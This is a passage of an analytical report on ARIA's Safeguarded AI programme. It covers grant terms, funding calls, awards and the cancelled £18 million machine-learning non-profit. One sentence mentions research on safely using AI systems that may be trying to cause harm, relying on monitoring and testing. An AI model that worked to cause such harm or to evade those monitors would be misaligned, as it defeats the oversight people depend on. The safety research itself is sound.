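| Application | Concept paper, then full proposal | Single application |
| Reviewers besides the Programme Director | At least one external reviewer for the concept paper; at least three reviewers for the full proposal, two of them external | At least one, usually from ARIA's staff |
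| Grounds for rejection before full review | Format, eligibility or scope | Format, eligibility, scope or quality |
| Scores | For each criterion and overall | Overall only |
| What the project must fit | The programme's goals and the rest of the portfolio | The opportunity space, a broader theme |
| Meetings | Merit review meeting and selection meeting | Neither required |
| Final approval | Chief executive | Chief technology officer |

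The conflict rule is the same for seeds, and ARIA brings in an outside reviewer for them only when there is a conflict of interest or its own staff lack the expertise.

A seed can be worth £10,000 to £500,000, including VAT, and last up to three years. A team can therefore receive £500,000 without anyone outside ARIA reading its application. A light review is sensible for £10,000, since a full one might cost almost as much as the grant, but it is harder to defend at the top of the range. Timaeus's £186,017 grant under Safeguarded AI was well below the limit for a seed, yet the standard process for a programme project of that size calls for three reviewers besides the director.

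ARIA also asks for less paperwork from seed projects. They usually have two or three milestones and need no detailed project plan. A member of the programme team can run the quarterly check-ins instead of the director. ARIA expects many of the ideas to prove unworkable, and considers that an excellent result if the idea was good and the method sound.

### Four kinds of research agreement

Once ARIA has selected a team, it carries out due diligence and agrees the activities, milestones and budget with them. It has published only an outline of its due diligence process. The initial screening has already covered identity, national security and conflicts of interest, and ARIA may ask for more information depending on the project's complexity, value and risks.

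The type of agreement depends on the recipient and how mature the research is. ARIA measures maturity in technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in use).

| Recipient | Research | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| University or other body that is not an enterprise | Levels 1 to 6 | Standard Grant Agreement |
| Enterprise | Basic research, levels 1 to 3 | Basic Research Grant Agreement |
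| Enterprise | More mature research, levels 3 to 6 | Research Contract |
| Individual outside any organisation who is not an enterprise | Levels 1 to 6 | Research Grant to an Individual |

An enterprise here means any organisation that offers goods or services on a market, whatever its legal form, as defined in the Subsidy Control Act 2022. A charity can be one, and so can part of a university when it does commercial research for a drug company. ARIA uses different agreements to comply with the Act, which is probably why its published lists record some research awards, such as the Manufacturing Technology Centre's, as contracts.

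Level 3 falls under both agreements for enterprises, so ARIA has some discretion over which one to use. The choice affects what a company earns, because a research contract can include a profit of up to 10% and a grant cannot include any.

### What a grant pays for

ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) contains its terms for universities as of October 2024. In August 2025, ARIA used a revised version for a £1.04 million grant to Southern Cross University in Australia. That letter, *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world* (2025), belongs to a climate programme, but most of its conditions are the same as in the 2024 letter.

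ARIA pays 100% of a project's eligible costs. For a university, these include the full economic cost of the research, which covers salaries, equipment and a share of overheads such as buildings and administration. Research councils normally pay 80% of the full economic cost, and the university covers the rest. ARIA argues that paying in full gives universities more equal access to its funding, because some can subsidise research from other income far more easily than others. It also expects its projects to push universities beyond their usual pace.

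Organisations outside academia can claim overheads of 25% on labour and 5% on external costs, or use their own rate if they can provide evidence for it. At the flat rates, a start-up that spent £200,000 on salaries and £40,000 on outside suppliers could claim another £52,000. Grant recipients cannot claim for paid lobbying or take money from another funder for the same activities.

ARIA normally pays quarterly in arrears. The recipient spends the money, submits a claim with evidence by the fifth working day after the quarter ends, and receives payment within 30 days of ARIA approving the claim. A recipient that pays a salary in April may therefore not be reimbursed until August. Most universities can absorb the delay, but a start-up with little cash may struggle, and ARIA sometimes agrees to pay monthly instead.

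ARIA explained in 2024 that it pays for evidenced costs and progress towards the research outcomes, not for delivering milestones, so a team that misses a milestone does not automatically lose a payment. Milestones matter more at the quarterly review, after which ARIA can let the project continue unchanged, raise or lower its budget, redefine the milestones, demand remedial work or end the grant. The recipient cannot unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA asks for. ARIA also rates each project red, amber or green, and expects many to spend much of their time at amber because ambitious research is uncertain.

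The 2025 letter gives ARIA a little more control. It includes "go/no-go" milestones, at which ARIA alone decides whether to end the grant. It also no longer lists changes to the grant amount among the review decisions that both sides must record in a signed variation. The practical effect of dropping this item is unclear, since other clauses still require a signed variation for any change to the agreement.

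### Who profits from the results

The recipient owns the intellectual property it creates with the grant and keeps whatever it owned before. It should try to commercialise results that have commercial potential. If it decides not to, ARIA may ask it to hand over the rights, but under the standard terms the recipient does not have to agree.

ARIA limits how much a university can take from a company that uses the results. Researchers who want to commercialise their own invention get the first chance to negotiate for it. If the university licenses or transfers the invention to a start-up, it can take up to 10% of the shares, measured before outside investment, or charge a royalty. The royalty can be at most 0.5% of net sales for low-margin products, 1% for medium-margin products and 2% for high-margin products, and it applies only to total sales above £50 million.

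ARIA justifies these limits by saying that it has already paid the full economic cost of the research and wants to leave more of the spin-out company for its founders and investors. The limits don't cover shares that a university buys for cash on the same terms as other investors, and the university can take a larger stake in return for facilities, staff or older inventions that it contributes separately. A university's technology transfer office might well object to the limits, since it depends on successful spin-outs to pay for the many that fail.

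ARIA also charges a fee when the benefit may go abroad. If a university licenses an invention to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters outside the UK, the university must collect an extra 25% of whatever it receives and pass this to ARIA. The same applies if a foreign company later buys a British licensee. ARIA calls this "a small royalty fee", which is fair for royalties. For example, if an American-owned start-up has sold £80 million of a high-margin product and owes the university 2% of the £30 million above the threshold, it pays the university £600,000 and the fee adds £150,000, or about 0.2% of sales. The fee could be much larger if the university took shares, because it also applies to the value of shares and exit payments.

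Finally, British government bodies must be able to buy products based on the invention at a price no higher than any other customer pays for the same quantity.

### Ending a grant

Either side can end a standard grant at any time with 60 days' notice. If ARIA ends it, ARIA pays the unavoidable costs of cancelling subcontracts and the normal costs of laying off named staff whom the recipient hired for the project. It does not pay compensation for research the recipient can no longer do. If ARIA has agreed to fund a student's whole PhD, it keeps paying even if the project ends early, and the student and supervisor adjust the topic.

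This clause shifts much of the risk of a change of plan from ARIA to the recipient, which may have turned down other work or hired people on longer contracts. It also makes ARIA's approach to research possible, because a director who could not stop projects early would have little money to move to those that were working.

If a recipient defaults, ARIA can act immediately unless the problem can be fixed, in which case it must first give the recipient a chance to fix it. Defaults include misleading statements in the application, insolvency and a takeover that raises national security concerns. A recipient also defaults if it takes money from a third party whose activities, in ARIA's opinion, are likely to damage the reputation of ARIA or the project. If a key researcher leaves, the recipient has 60 days to propose a successor or agree to transfer the grant to another organisation. ARIA can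 end the grant if it accepts neither the successor nor the transfer.

ARIA can end the agreement and demand back everything it has paid if there is bribery or fraud, or if the grant is ruled an unlawful subsidy. The second ground seems harsh, because ARIA chose the type of agreement and the recipient may have done nothing wrong.

### Publishing the research and the agreement

Recipients can publish their results, but should give ARIA 30 days' notice where practicable and must give at least 48 hours. The notice gives ARIA a chance to suggest applying for a patent first, since publication can make an invention unpatentable. The clause does not let ARIA block the paper. Both sides must agree on any press release about the grant.

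ARIA may publish a summary of the agreement with confidential information removed. The 2025 letter also allows it to publish the project's milestones, after letting the recipient ask for changes to any confidential parts. A university that receives a freedom-of-information request about its grant must tell ARIA and let it comment before releasing anything, though the university still decides what to release.

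Recipients must keep their financial records for seven years after the project ends, and ARIA can audit them throughout that time. An accountant must also certify that recipients spent the money on the project.

### The refusal to negotiate

ARIA negotiates what a team will do and what it will cost, but not the funding conditions. ARIA stated this for opportunity seeds in October 2025 and, in Ammann's call of May 2026, for Safeguarded AI's builders of secure software. It may have been more flexible earlier, since the 2024 grant template has a space for "any agreed amendments" to the conditions. In Southern Cross University's letter, ARIA filled that space with "Not Used".

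ARIA says it uses fixed contract terms so that research can start quickly, and it asks applicants to confirm that they have read the terms before they apply. Fixed terms also stop a large university with good lawyers from getting a better deal than a two-person start-up. But an organisation whose own policies conflict with a clause, for example on spin-outs or liability, has to change or waive the policy or turn down the money.

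ARIA does adapt the terms for a whole programme to suit its own goals, although an individual recipient cannot change them to fit its circumstances. Southern Cross University has to place its patents and experimental data under a pledge that covers the climate programme, which the 2024 template does not require. For the cybersecurity call, ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and gives itself stronger powers over inventions that nobody commercialises.

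### Research contracts

Companies doing more mature research accept closer control. Under ARIA's *Research Contract Agreement* (2024), a company carries out research at ARIA's direction to benefit ARIA's programmes. It must complete the work to a specification and guarantee that ARIA's use of the new intellectual property will not infringe anyone else's rights. If ARIA reasonably decides that progress is unsatisfactory, it can suspend payment for the affected part of the work. If the suspension lasts two months, the whole agreement ends automatically.

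In return for the profit margin, the company owes the government more than a grant recipient does. It must sell any resulting products to British government bodies at a discount until the discounts add up to a capped amount of ARIA's costs. An earlier version of the contract (ARIA, 2023) included the same kind of discount and also licensed the results to ARIA. Basic research grants to companies include commercial terms too, but only as a precaution, because ARIA (2024) does not expect such research to lead directly to a product.

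A research contract therefore looks much more like a purchase than a standard grant does. But even if ARIA were not itself excluded from procurement law, the law's research exemption would probably cover most such contracts.

### Terms for buying services

ARIA uses different terms for defined services, such as security testing. Its *Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Services* (2024) leave far more of the risk with the supplier.

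| | Standard grant | Service contract |
|---|---|---|
| What ARIA pays | Actual eligible costs, with no profit | Agreed charges, which can include profit |
| Missing or poor work | ARIA can demand remedial work, cut the grant or end it | ARIA can withhold payment, demand repeat work or a full refund, and claim damages |
| New intellectual property | Belongs to the recipient | Belongs to ARIA, or to the supplier with a permanent free licence for ARIA |
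| Ending the agreement without a breach | Either side, with 60 days' notice | ARIA, with one month's notice; the supplier has no equivalent right |
| Limit on liability | The maximum value of the grant, with some exceptions | An agreed sum, but no limit for the supplier on claims about data protection, intellectual property or confidentiality |
| Negotiation of terms | Refused | Possible |

The difference makes sense because a research team cannot promise that its idea will work, while a testing firm can promise to run a test and deliver a report by a set date. Deadlines in a service contract are strict, and if a supplier delivers late, ARIA can recover the cost of hiring someone else. The supplier must also compensate ARIA for claims that third parties bring over the service.

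Under Ammann's call, suppliers' service terms "may be refined during negotiations", but the research teams could not negotiate theirs. ARIA is free to make substantial changes to the terms of a purchase after receiving final tenders, which an ordinary public body normally could not do because a rival might have bid differently under the new terms.

Suppliers also agree to more specific disclosure than grant recipients do. ARIA may publish the supplier's name and approximate size, a short description of the service, how and when it awarded the contract, and the contract's length and total charges.

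## 2024 to early 2025: The calls for theory, applications, social questions and tools

ARIA opened four calls for Safeguarded AI between April 2024 and February 2025. The first funded mathematical theory, the next two possible applications and research on social questions, and the last and largest software tools. Their budgets totalled £26.5 million, a little under half of the programme's £59 million.

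| Call | Opened | Deadline | Results due | Budget | Awards expected | Projects could run for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 (theory) | 11 April 2024 | 28 May 2024 | 10 July 2024 | Up to £3.5m | 10 to 16 | Until September 2025 |
| TA3 (applications), phase one | 7 August 2024 | 2 October 2024 | 18 November 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 | 15 months |
| TA1.4 (socio-technical integration), phase one | 15 October 2024 | 2 January 2025 | 11 February 2025 | £3.4m | 2 to 6 | 18 months |
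| TA1.2 (backend) and TA1.3 (interfaces) | 11 February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 7 May 2025 | £14.2m | 3 to 6 | 27 months (TA1.2) or 30 months (TA1.3) |

Individuals, companies, universities and non-profits could apply to all four calls. ARIA asked for full proposals each time, without requiring a concept paper first. It told applicants for the theory call that they had a longer deadline instead. In the three later calls, it limited proposals to four pages, or seven for a team that wanted to build both kinds of tool.

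ARIA became stricter about location after the first call. Theory applicants based abroad had to explain how their project would help the programme in the UK. From August 2024, ARIA required most applicants to do more than half of the work in the UK, measured by both cost and staff time, though it could make exceptions.

### Theory first

ARIA said in the theory call that it began with TA1.1 because most of the programme's thesis depended on progress in this research. It wanted a single mathematical language, or a small family of them, for models, specifications and proofs. Mathematicians already have good languages for parts of this task, such as differential equations for the current in a power line and Markov processes for equipment that fails at random. They need other methods for a neural network that controls the grid. A proof about the whole grid needs all of these methods, but researchers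 in one field often don't know those of the others.

The language also has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers sometimes know the odds of a failure, and sometimes know only that the odds lie within a range. ARIA's definition of correctness covers both. If 𝒫 is the set of models consistent with what the engineers know, and ε is the highest risk that society will accept, then a system is safe only if

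P(harm) ≤ ε for every P in 𝒫.

Suppose a blackout happens only when two independent parts fail in the same year, and each has a chance of failing somewhere between 1% and 3%. At 2% each, the chance of a blackout is 0.04%, which is within a limit of 0.05%. At 3% each it is 0.09%, so the grid does not pass, even though it would have passed in a calculation based on the middle of the range.

ARIA asked each applicant to pick one problem that might well need solving to reach the eventual solution, to state what theorems would count as success, and to compare two or three ways of getting there. It did not yet want software, apart from early prototypes and work in proof assistants, programs that help people write and check proofs. It was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, or to let someone early in their career lead a project. It also invited people who make teaching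 materials, such as mathematics videos, because few engineers know the more abstract mathematics involved.

The first phase was exploratory. ARIA planned to decide in March 2025 whether to fund a second phase, with about £1.9 million for the year from September 2025. Existing Creators would have to reapply, and newcomers could apply too. By the end, one lead author was to have combined the results into a dissertation-length definition of the languages. ARIA chose not to appoint the lead author at the start because it thought the best candidate would probably stand out during phase one.

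This plan required the teams to cooperate. ARIA intended to survey all the Creators confidentially twice a year about how useful and collaborative the others were. It described the survey as a way to approximate each team's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the value of a joint result among its contributors. A team's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose team A's result alone is worth 2, team B's alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 10. If A joins first, it adds 2 and B adds 8. If B joins first, it adds nothing and A adds 10. The averages are 6 for A and 4 for B, so B gets substantial credit even though its result is useless without A's.

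A survey can reward this kind of contribution, which a count of published papers would miss. But the respondents would also be competing for a smaller second-phase budget, and could gain by marking down a rival. ARIA did not explain how it would guard against that.

ARIA also required TA1.1 teams to publish their work under open licences and to promise not to use any patents aggressively. It later applied similar rules to the rest of TA1. It hoped that governments and companies that did not trust one another could eventually use the same platform to check claims about AI systems, and they would be unlikely to rely on one they could not inspect.

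### Applications before the tools existed

ARIA opened the applications (TA3) call in August 2024, about three months later than planned. ARIA wanted TA3 to challenge the claim that AI with safety guarantees would have no economic value beyond that of ordinary AI. The call's most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using a Safeguarded AI system in practice by 2028, in a field where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds.

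The call had two tracks. Track 1 was for product developers, such as a start-up that wanted to build software for hospitals or a network operator with its own development team. Track 2 was for organisations that might use such a product but did not want to build one. They would supply data, explain how they worked and comment on what the developers produced. ARIA let each team mark information that could not leave the programme without that team's permission, since a company may be reluctant to reveal its operations to strangers.

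ARIA looked for fields where the science was settled and the difficulty came from having many interacting parts. Each field needed an existing way of doing the job to compare a new system with, and the lack of reliable AI had to be a serious obstacle to automation. The system's behaviour could not depend too heavily on small differences in its starting state. ARIA's examples included balancing an electricity grid, routing buses, running clinical trials and managing drug supplies. It also listed weather prediction, which fits the last condition poorly because the weather is the standard example of a system in which small differences grow quickly.

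Verified software was out of scope. ARIA thought it very suitable for a simple version of the gatekeeper, but the agency's mission was to change people's minds about what was possible, and it believed AI researchers already considered verified software possible and valuable. ARIA promised a separate call for it, and less than two years later cybersecurity was the programme's first priority.

Unlike the theory teams, TA3 teams could keep their work proprietary. ARIA asked only for a licence to use their data in non-commercial research elsewhere in the programme. Companies would have had much less reason to develop products they had to give away.

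### What the first phase of TA3 was meant to buy

Phase one was a set of pilots, some possibly part-time, that would run until the end of March 2026. Each team had to find out what customers needed, obtain data or a simulator, design tests and work out how a product might reach users. It also had to write a "curriculum" of test problems that started with easy versions of the customer's problem and became harder.

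A team working on the electricity grid might start with five power stations and one town. It would write the model and the specification by hand, then repeat the exercise for a region with wind farms and batteries, where supply and demand are harder to predict. At each step it would record how well the operator's current methods performed. The theory teams could try to express these problems in their new languages, and the teams building machine-learning tools could try to solve them. ARIA wanted the problems early because it intended to use them as benchmarks for the whole programme.

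ARIA planned to choose two to four teams for phase two in early 2026. The teams would work full-time, each in a different field, and use prototypes from the other technical areas to build a proof of concept and then a product. ARIA gave the budget as £8.2 million in one part of the call and £8.4 million in another. The pilot teams would have to apply again, and new applicants could compete with them. The government's notice of the call described this more simply, as two to four successful groups that would advance.

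An average pilot would therefore cost £540,000, and an average phase-two project between about £2 million and £4 million. The pilots would let ARIA find out which fields were suitable before it spent the larger sums. At the lower estimate, the two phases together would cost £13.6 million, and 40% of that would go on the pilots.

As a rough calculation of when the pilots would be worth their cost, suppose 30% of the proposed fields are suitable and reviewers can't tell which from a four-page proposal. If a full project costs £2.7 million, ARIA could skip the pilots and fund five projects with the £13.6 million, of which 1.5 on average would be in suitable fields. If it ran the pilots first, it could afford only three full projects, and would need to choose suitable fields at least half the time to do as well. If the pilots revealed exactly which fields were suitable, all three projects could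 be in suitable fields.

The pilots had two further advantages. A losing pilot would still have produced test problems for other teams, and a winning one would have finished some of the work that a full project requires. However, the pilots would take up to 15 months of a programme that ends in 2027. On balance the design seems sensible, because a proposal can describe a customer's problem convincingly without revealing that the customer has no usable data.

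ARIA did not go on to phase two as planned, and instead turned the area into TA2 (applications) when it changed the programme's strategy.

### Who decides what is safe enough

In October 2024, ARIA opened the TA1.4 call for social scientists who could work on how to set the limit ε in a safety specification, and on related questions. The limit cannot be derived mathematically, so someone has to choose it. Six months earlier, the programme's first plan had included this research in TA2 (machine learning).

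One question in the TA1.4 call was how to find out what risks the public will accept. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation sometimes use a curve that sets the maximum frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. A curve might allow accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 10,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more deaths at most once in a million years. Because accidents ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare, this curve restricts large disasters more strictly than a limit on expected deaths would. ARIA wanted to adapt such curves to AI.

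ARIA also asked for bargaining and voting methods that could turn conflicting preferences into one specification, and for ways to let members of the public deliberate before they stated their preferences. For example, one group of customers might accept more blackouts for cheaper electricity, while another, which includes hospitals, might not. A mathematical rule can eliminate plans that are worse for everyone than some alternative, but many plans usually remain, and choosing between them requires a view about fairness.

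The call also covered the organisations that would develop Safeguarded AI, and the people who might lose their jobs if it succeeded. ARIA suggested that TA1.4 teams could test the governance plans of the future TA2 (machine learning) organisation, which might then write the teams' decision-making processes into its bylaws. ARIA later cancelled TA2, so the organisation that was meant to use this part of the research was never created.

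TA1.4 also had a second phase, with a further £1 million to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI on society. ARIA expected to open the call for that phase in late 2026, once there was a technology to evaluate. ARIA's archive of past calls does not include a call for this phase.

### Tools, and a different kind of checkpoint

The last of the four calls offered more money than the other three combined. ARIA wanted software companies and similar organisations, ideally ones that had built unusual products for several groups of users at once. It did not expect one team to have all the necessary skills, or to have finished hiring before starting work. Innovate UK Business Connect, a government-backed network that advertised the call, told its members that ARIA had set no funding limit per project.

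The TA1.2 software had to keep every version of a model and check proofs in several formats. With a TA1.3 interface, an engineer might ask an AI assistant to draft a model of a railway junction, find the mistake in the draft and check whether an old proof still holds after the correction. ARIA planned to judge TA1.3 by what the programme's other Creators thought of the results.

ARIA said in the tools call that it would not fund software for running AI agents in general, or AI safety work that did not involve formal, quantitative guarantees.

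For theory and applications, ARIA had planned a short first phase followed by a new competition. For TA1.2 and TA1.3, it instead selected teams for the whole period and added a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. The first-year tests were modest. A TA1.2 team had to show that it could identify and fully define what the software needed to do. A TA1.3 team had to identify a small set of interfaces, then design them and try them out. Teams that passed would continue, possibly on a larger scale, and ARIA could change the direction of the others or close them down.

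A team that passes such a checkpoint can continue without writing another proposal or wondering whether to lay off its programmers. Continuity matters more for software than for theory, because a new team would have to learn someone else's half-finished code. However, ARIA compares the team only with that team's own targets, and a better team that appears in the meantime cannot apply.

### What each call needed from the others

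ARIA could not finish one technical area before starting the next, because some of them depended on each other. The tool builders needed a theory to implement. The theorists needed realistic problems to test their languages on, which were to come from the applications teams. But the applications teams could not build their products without the tools. Splitting TA3 into two phases addressed this, since TA3 could supply problems in the first phase and use the tools in the second. TA1.4 also had two phases, the first for research to influence the design and the second for evaluating the finished technology.

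ARIA still had to overlap the stages more than this logic would suggest. It opened the tools call in February 2025, a month before it was due to decide on the second phase of theory and while it was still signing agreements with the applications teams. The first-phase theory projects had until September 2025 to finish. ARIA was therefore asking companies to bid to build software based on mathematics that did not yet exist, which is why the first-year test for TA1.2 covered requirements rather than working code.

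ARIA probably hurried because of the programme's end date. If it had waited for the second phase of theory to finish in September 2026, a backend team would have had only 15 months left for 27 months of work.

The overlap was riskiest for the second phase of applications. ARIA intended to choose those teams in early 2026, but the go/no-go decision on the tools was not due until that summer. ARIA would have committed about £8 million to products before deciding whether to finish the software those products were supposed to use.

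### Awards compared with expectations

ARIA publishes quarterly lists of agreements worth more than £25,000. The lists give the programme but not the technical area, so some totals below depend on matching recipients, dates and project lengths to the calls. The values include VAT where it applies.

| Call | Awards expected | Awards made | Budget | Value of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 (theory) | 10 to 16 | 22 | Up to £3.5m | Not given by technical area |
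| TA3 (applications), phase one | About 10 | 9 | £5.4m | £4.03m for eight; probably about £4.8m for all nine |
| TA1.4 (socio-technical integration), phase one | 2 to 6 | 6 | £3.4m | £3.07m |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 (tools) | 3 to 6 | Probably 6 | £14.2m | Probably £14.2m |

Theory is the only area in which ARIA clearly made more awards than it expected. If it kept to the £3.5 million, the awards averaged at most £159,000, whereas 16 awards would have averaged about £219,000. Some were much smaller, such as one of the programme's first grants, which ARIA (2024) recorded on 21 August 2024 and which gave an individual £51,560 for a year. Funding more, smaller projects suited an exploratory phase, but it left the eventual lead author with more approaches to reconcile.

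By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. All had originally been due to end by September 2025, so ARIA evidently continued to fund theory. It had promised a second theory call that would be open to newcomers, but its archive has none. It seems to have extended existing grants in at least some cases. In May 2026, for example, it added £852,894 and 14 months to a grant held by Topos Research UK, which has one of the active theory projects. A closed project has not necessarily failed, since the team may have solved its problem or found other funding.

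ARIA funded nine teams under the applications call, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Eight agreements in ARIA's list for January to March 2025 fit this call. They range from £119,189 for Lindus Health, a company that runs clinical trials, to £769,154 for one of the Oxford teams. Five are grants to universities and three are contracts with companies.

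The ninth team was probably HASH, the start-up that studied pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA was already paying HASH in April 2025, before the tools teams had signed. A later amendment implies that HASH had a research contract worth £818,134. If ARIA had not already increased that amount, the total for the nine teams would be about £4.85 million.

Two of the pilots, HASH and the University of Birmingham, later received large awards through amendments to their existing agreements rather than through the open competition that ARIA had described in 2024. ARIA's list of amendments for April to June 2026 records an extra £5.69 million for the HASH contract and £886,268 for Birmingham, whose grant rose from £623,522 to £1.51 million. The extra money for HASH alone was more than the whole budget for phase one.

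The six TA1.4 teams are easier to identify, because ARIA names them and its list for April to June 2025 includes the three that had not signed by March. The awards varied widely.

| Recipient | Project | Length | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Warwick | Combining people's safety preferences through social choice theory | 16 months | £1,150,801 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Public deliberation about AI specifications | 18 months | £849,988 |
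| University of Birmingham | Verifying AI safety while preserving privacy | 17 months | £583,279 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Developing a research field around better formal models of society | 18 months | £299,367 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Governance of organisations that develop advanced AI | 6 months | £152,625 |
| Institute for Law & AI | AI systems that follow the law | 9 months | £34,272 |

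Seven agreements fit the call for tools. ARIA signed one with Adjoint Labs in June 2025 (£574,961), and its list for July to September has the other six: Obsidian Systems (£3,998,455), Ink & Switch (£3,202,021), HASH (£3,039,947), Topos Research UK (£1,439,364), its sister organisation the Topos Institute (£1,140,529) and University College London (£759,728). With a one-month letter of intent that HASH received in June, the total is £14,199,104, which is within £1,000 of the budget and suggests that these are the right agreements. If the two Topos organisations count as one team, there were six teams, the most ARIA had expected.

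Topos had already won theory funding, and HASH had probably run an applications pilot. ARIA had told theory applicants that winners could still apply to later calls. It may therefore have used small early grants to learn about teams as well as ideas, although a team already in the programme would also have known better than an outsider what ARIA wanted.

ARIA made at least one purchase under the programme without a call. ARIA (2024) recorded an £85,560 contract with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in October 2024 as a direct award.

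### The 12-month decision on tools

The tools agreements date from late June to early September 2025, so the go/no-go decisions were due in the summer of 2026. ARIA does not appear to have announced the results.

In April 2026 ARIA widened the scope of Ink & Switch's contract and raised its value by £1.71 million to £4.92 million, which it is unlikely to have done if it expected to close the project three months later. ARIA was also paying HASH, Obsidian Systems and Adjoint Labs that spring, but those payments are little evidence of whether it would continue their projects, because that decision was not yet due. In May ARIA described TA1 as fully funded, which suggests that it expected most of the teams to continue.

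The first-year tests had also become partly out of date by then, because ARIA had meant the backend to serve TA2's machine-learning teams as well as the theorists, and there were no longer any such teams. ARIA could have changed a team's direction instead of passing or failing it, and the extra scope for Ink & Switch may be an example.

### Opportunity seeds in Mathematics for Safe AI

ARIA also offered opportunity seeds in Mathematics for Safe AI, the opportunity space the programme then belonged to. It signed 13 seed agreements between June and September 2025, worth £4.42 million in total. The smallest was £87,889 and the largest £499,977, just below the £500,000 limit for a seed. They lasted between six months and two years, and ARIA recorded all of them as awarded by competition. It added another for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worth £202,324, in June 2026.

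A seed does not have to fit the programme's plan, so it can test a different route to safe AI, including one that would still work if the plan failed. Redwood Research, which received the largest of the 13, is best known for studying how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Its methods rely mostly on monitoring and testing rather than mathematical proof. ARIA's list does not give the subject of Redwood's seed, but the tools call would have excluded an approach of that kind. Three other seeds went to Ashgro, a non-profit that handles money and administration for AI safety projects, so the list does not name the researchers.

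At least one seed led to a much larger award. Galois, an American formal verification company, signed an eight-month contract for £177,006 in July 2025. In June 2026 ARIA extended it by 26 months and added £3.21 million, bringing the total to £3.38 million. That total is far too large for a seed, so the extra money almost certainly came from a programme budget.

Galois's original contract served as a cheap trial, because ARIA had seen the company work for most of a year before deciding to spend millions. But Galois had competed for a contract of £177,006, and ARIA's list of amendments does not show whether any other team could compete for the remaining £3.21 million.

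## 2025: The £18 million machine-learning award and its cancellation

In 2025 ARIA invited teams to compete for a single £18 million grant, almost a third of Safeguarded AI's budget. The winner would have run a non-profit organisation responsible for all the research in TA2 (machine learning). ARIA stopped the competition that autumn without choosing anyone, because its Programme Director had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon provide much of what the organisation was meant to develop. ARIA said it would spend the money on TA1's tools instead, and seems to have done so mainly by enlarging existing agreements. A few months later it also dropped the second phase of TA3.

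### What the organisation would have developed

The organisation would have trained copies of an existing frontier model for different jobs. ARIA set four objectives in its April 2025 call. In the example of an electricity grid, the first was AI that helps engineers turn what they know about the grid into a mathematical model that people can check. The second was AI that draws consistent conclusions from that model, since exact calculation is often too slow for a large one. The third was AI that works out whether a proposed action is safe. The fourth was to train the controller that proposes the actions.

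While the grid was running, the system would estimate an upper bound, u, on the probability that the controller's next action breaks the safety specification. It would carry out the action only if

u ≤ ε,

where ε is again the highest acceptable risk. If the limit is 0.05% and the controller wants to reroute power in a way that carries a blackout risk of at most 0.03%, the action goes ahead. At 0.2%, a backup controller takes over. The backup might keep more power stations in reserve, which costs more but is safe in a wider range of conditions.

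ARIA wanted to challenge the view that nobody could train such a system at a competitive cost, even if safety could be specified. It therefore asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did each job, so that it could compare the organisation's results with those of the tools.

### Why ARIA wanted one new non-profit

ARIA expected the research to be dangerous in the wrong hands if it succeeded. An AI system that can find the best way to run a power grid might also help someone find the best way to attack it. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes a single UK organisation working in a secure environment, with precautions against leaking model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and even most concrete ideas for algorithms. ARIA thought the organisation should keep most of its inventions as trade secrets, whereas it required the TA1 teams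 to publish their work under open licences.

Keeping the research in one place made secrecy easier. It also suited the technical plan, because the four objectives depended on one another and ARIA did not want separate teams working on them in isolation.

For-profit companies could not receive the grant, and universities could not host the research directly, because ARIA did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. Either could still set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The board's only mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity as a whole. ARIA also wanted world-class cybersecurity and the freedom to share information with foreign partners when that served the mission.

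However, ARIA would be relying on one organisation that might not yet exist. If it failed, the programme would have no machine-learning research, whereas the theory work was spread across 22 teams and could continue if one of them failed.

### Finding founders and paying them to plan

ARIA began looking for founders in August 2024, long before it offered any money. Its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) invited individuals and organisations to come forward. An AI laboratory could offer to create an affiliate, and a researcher without a team could ask to join one. ARIA said it might introduce people to each other.

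The competition itself had two phases.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2 April 2025 | 25 June 2025 |
| Deadline | 30 April 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
| Funding | Up to £1m in total | £18m |
| Awards | Up to five | One |
| Work funded | 3.5 months of planning | Research from early 2026 to the end of 2027 |
| Length of proposal | Up to 4 pages | 30 to 50 pages |
| Result due | 30 May 2025 | 17 November or December 2025 (ARIA gave both) |

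In phase one, ARIA paid teams to write their phase-two proposals. It expected each team to need the equivalent of one or two full-time staff. It also covered the legal and accountancy costs of setting up an organisation, which it does not normally fund. Teams could meet davidad and Bengio at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. If five teams had shared the full £1 million equally, each would have received £200,000.

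ARIA chose this arrangement to reduce the risk of making such a large award and to enable more teams to prepare a serious proposal. A new group with no institution behind it could hardly have designed a company, recruited a board and written a research plan without funding.

Phase two was nevertheless open to everyone. ARIA wanted as many strong teams as possible to apply, and a group that heard about phase one in April had only four weeks to submit a proposal. Teams that missed that deadline had until 17 August to send in three pages, and the successful ones would meet the programme's leaders but receive no money. A team that ARIA turned down at that stage could still enter phase two.

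An open second phase also meant that ARIA did not have to choose among five teams picked on the basis of four pages each. But the competition was uneven, because some entrants had been paid to prepare and had spent hours with the person who would recommend the winner. ARIA partly offset this by reserving the right to share the general ideas in a team's governance plans with its rivals, but not details that gave the team a particular advantage, such as whom it planned to recruit. Applicants who objected could explain why on ARIA's *Call for proposals* form for phase two.

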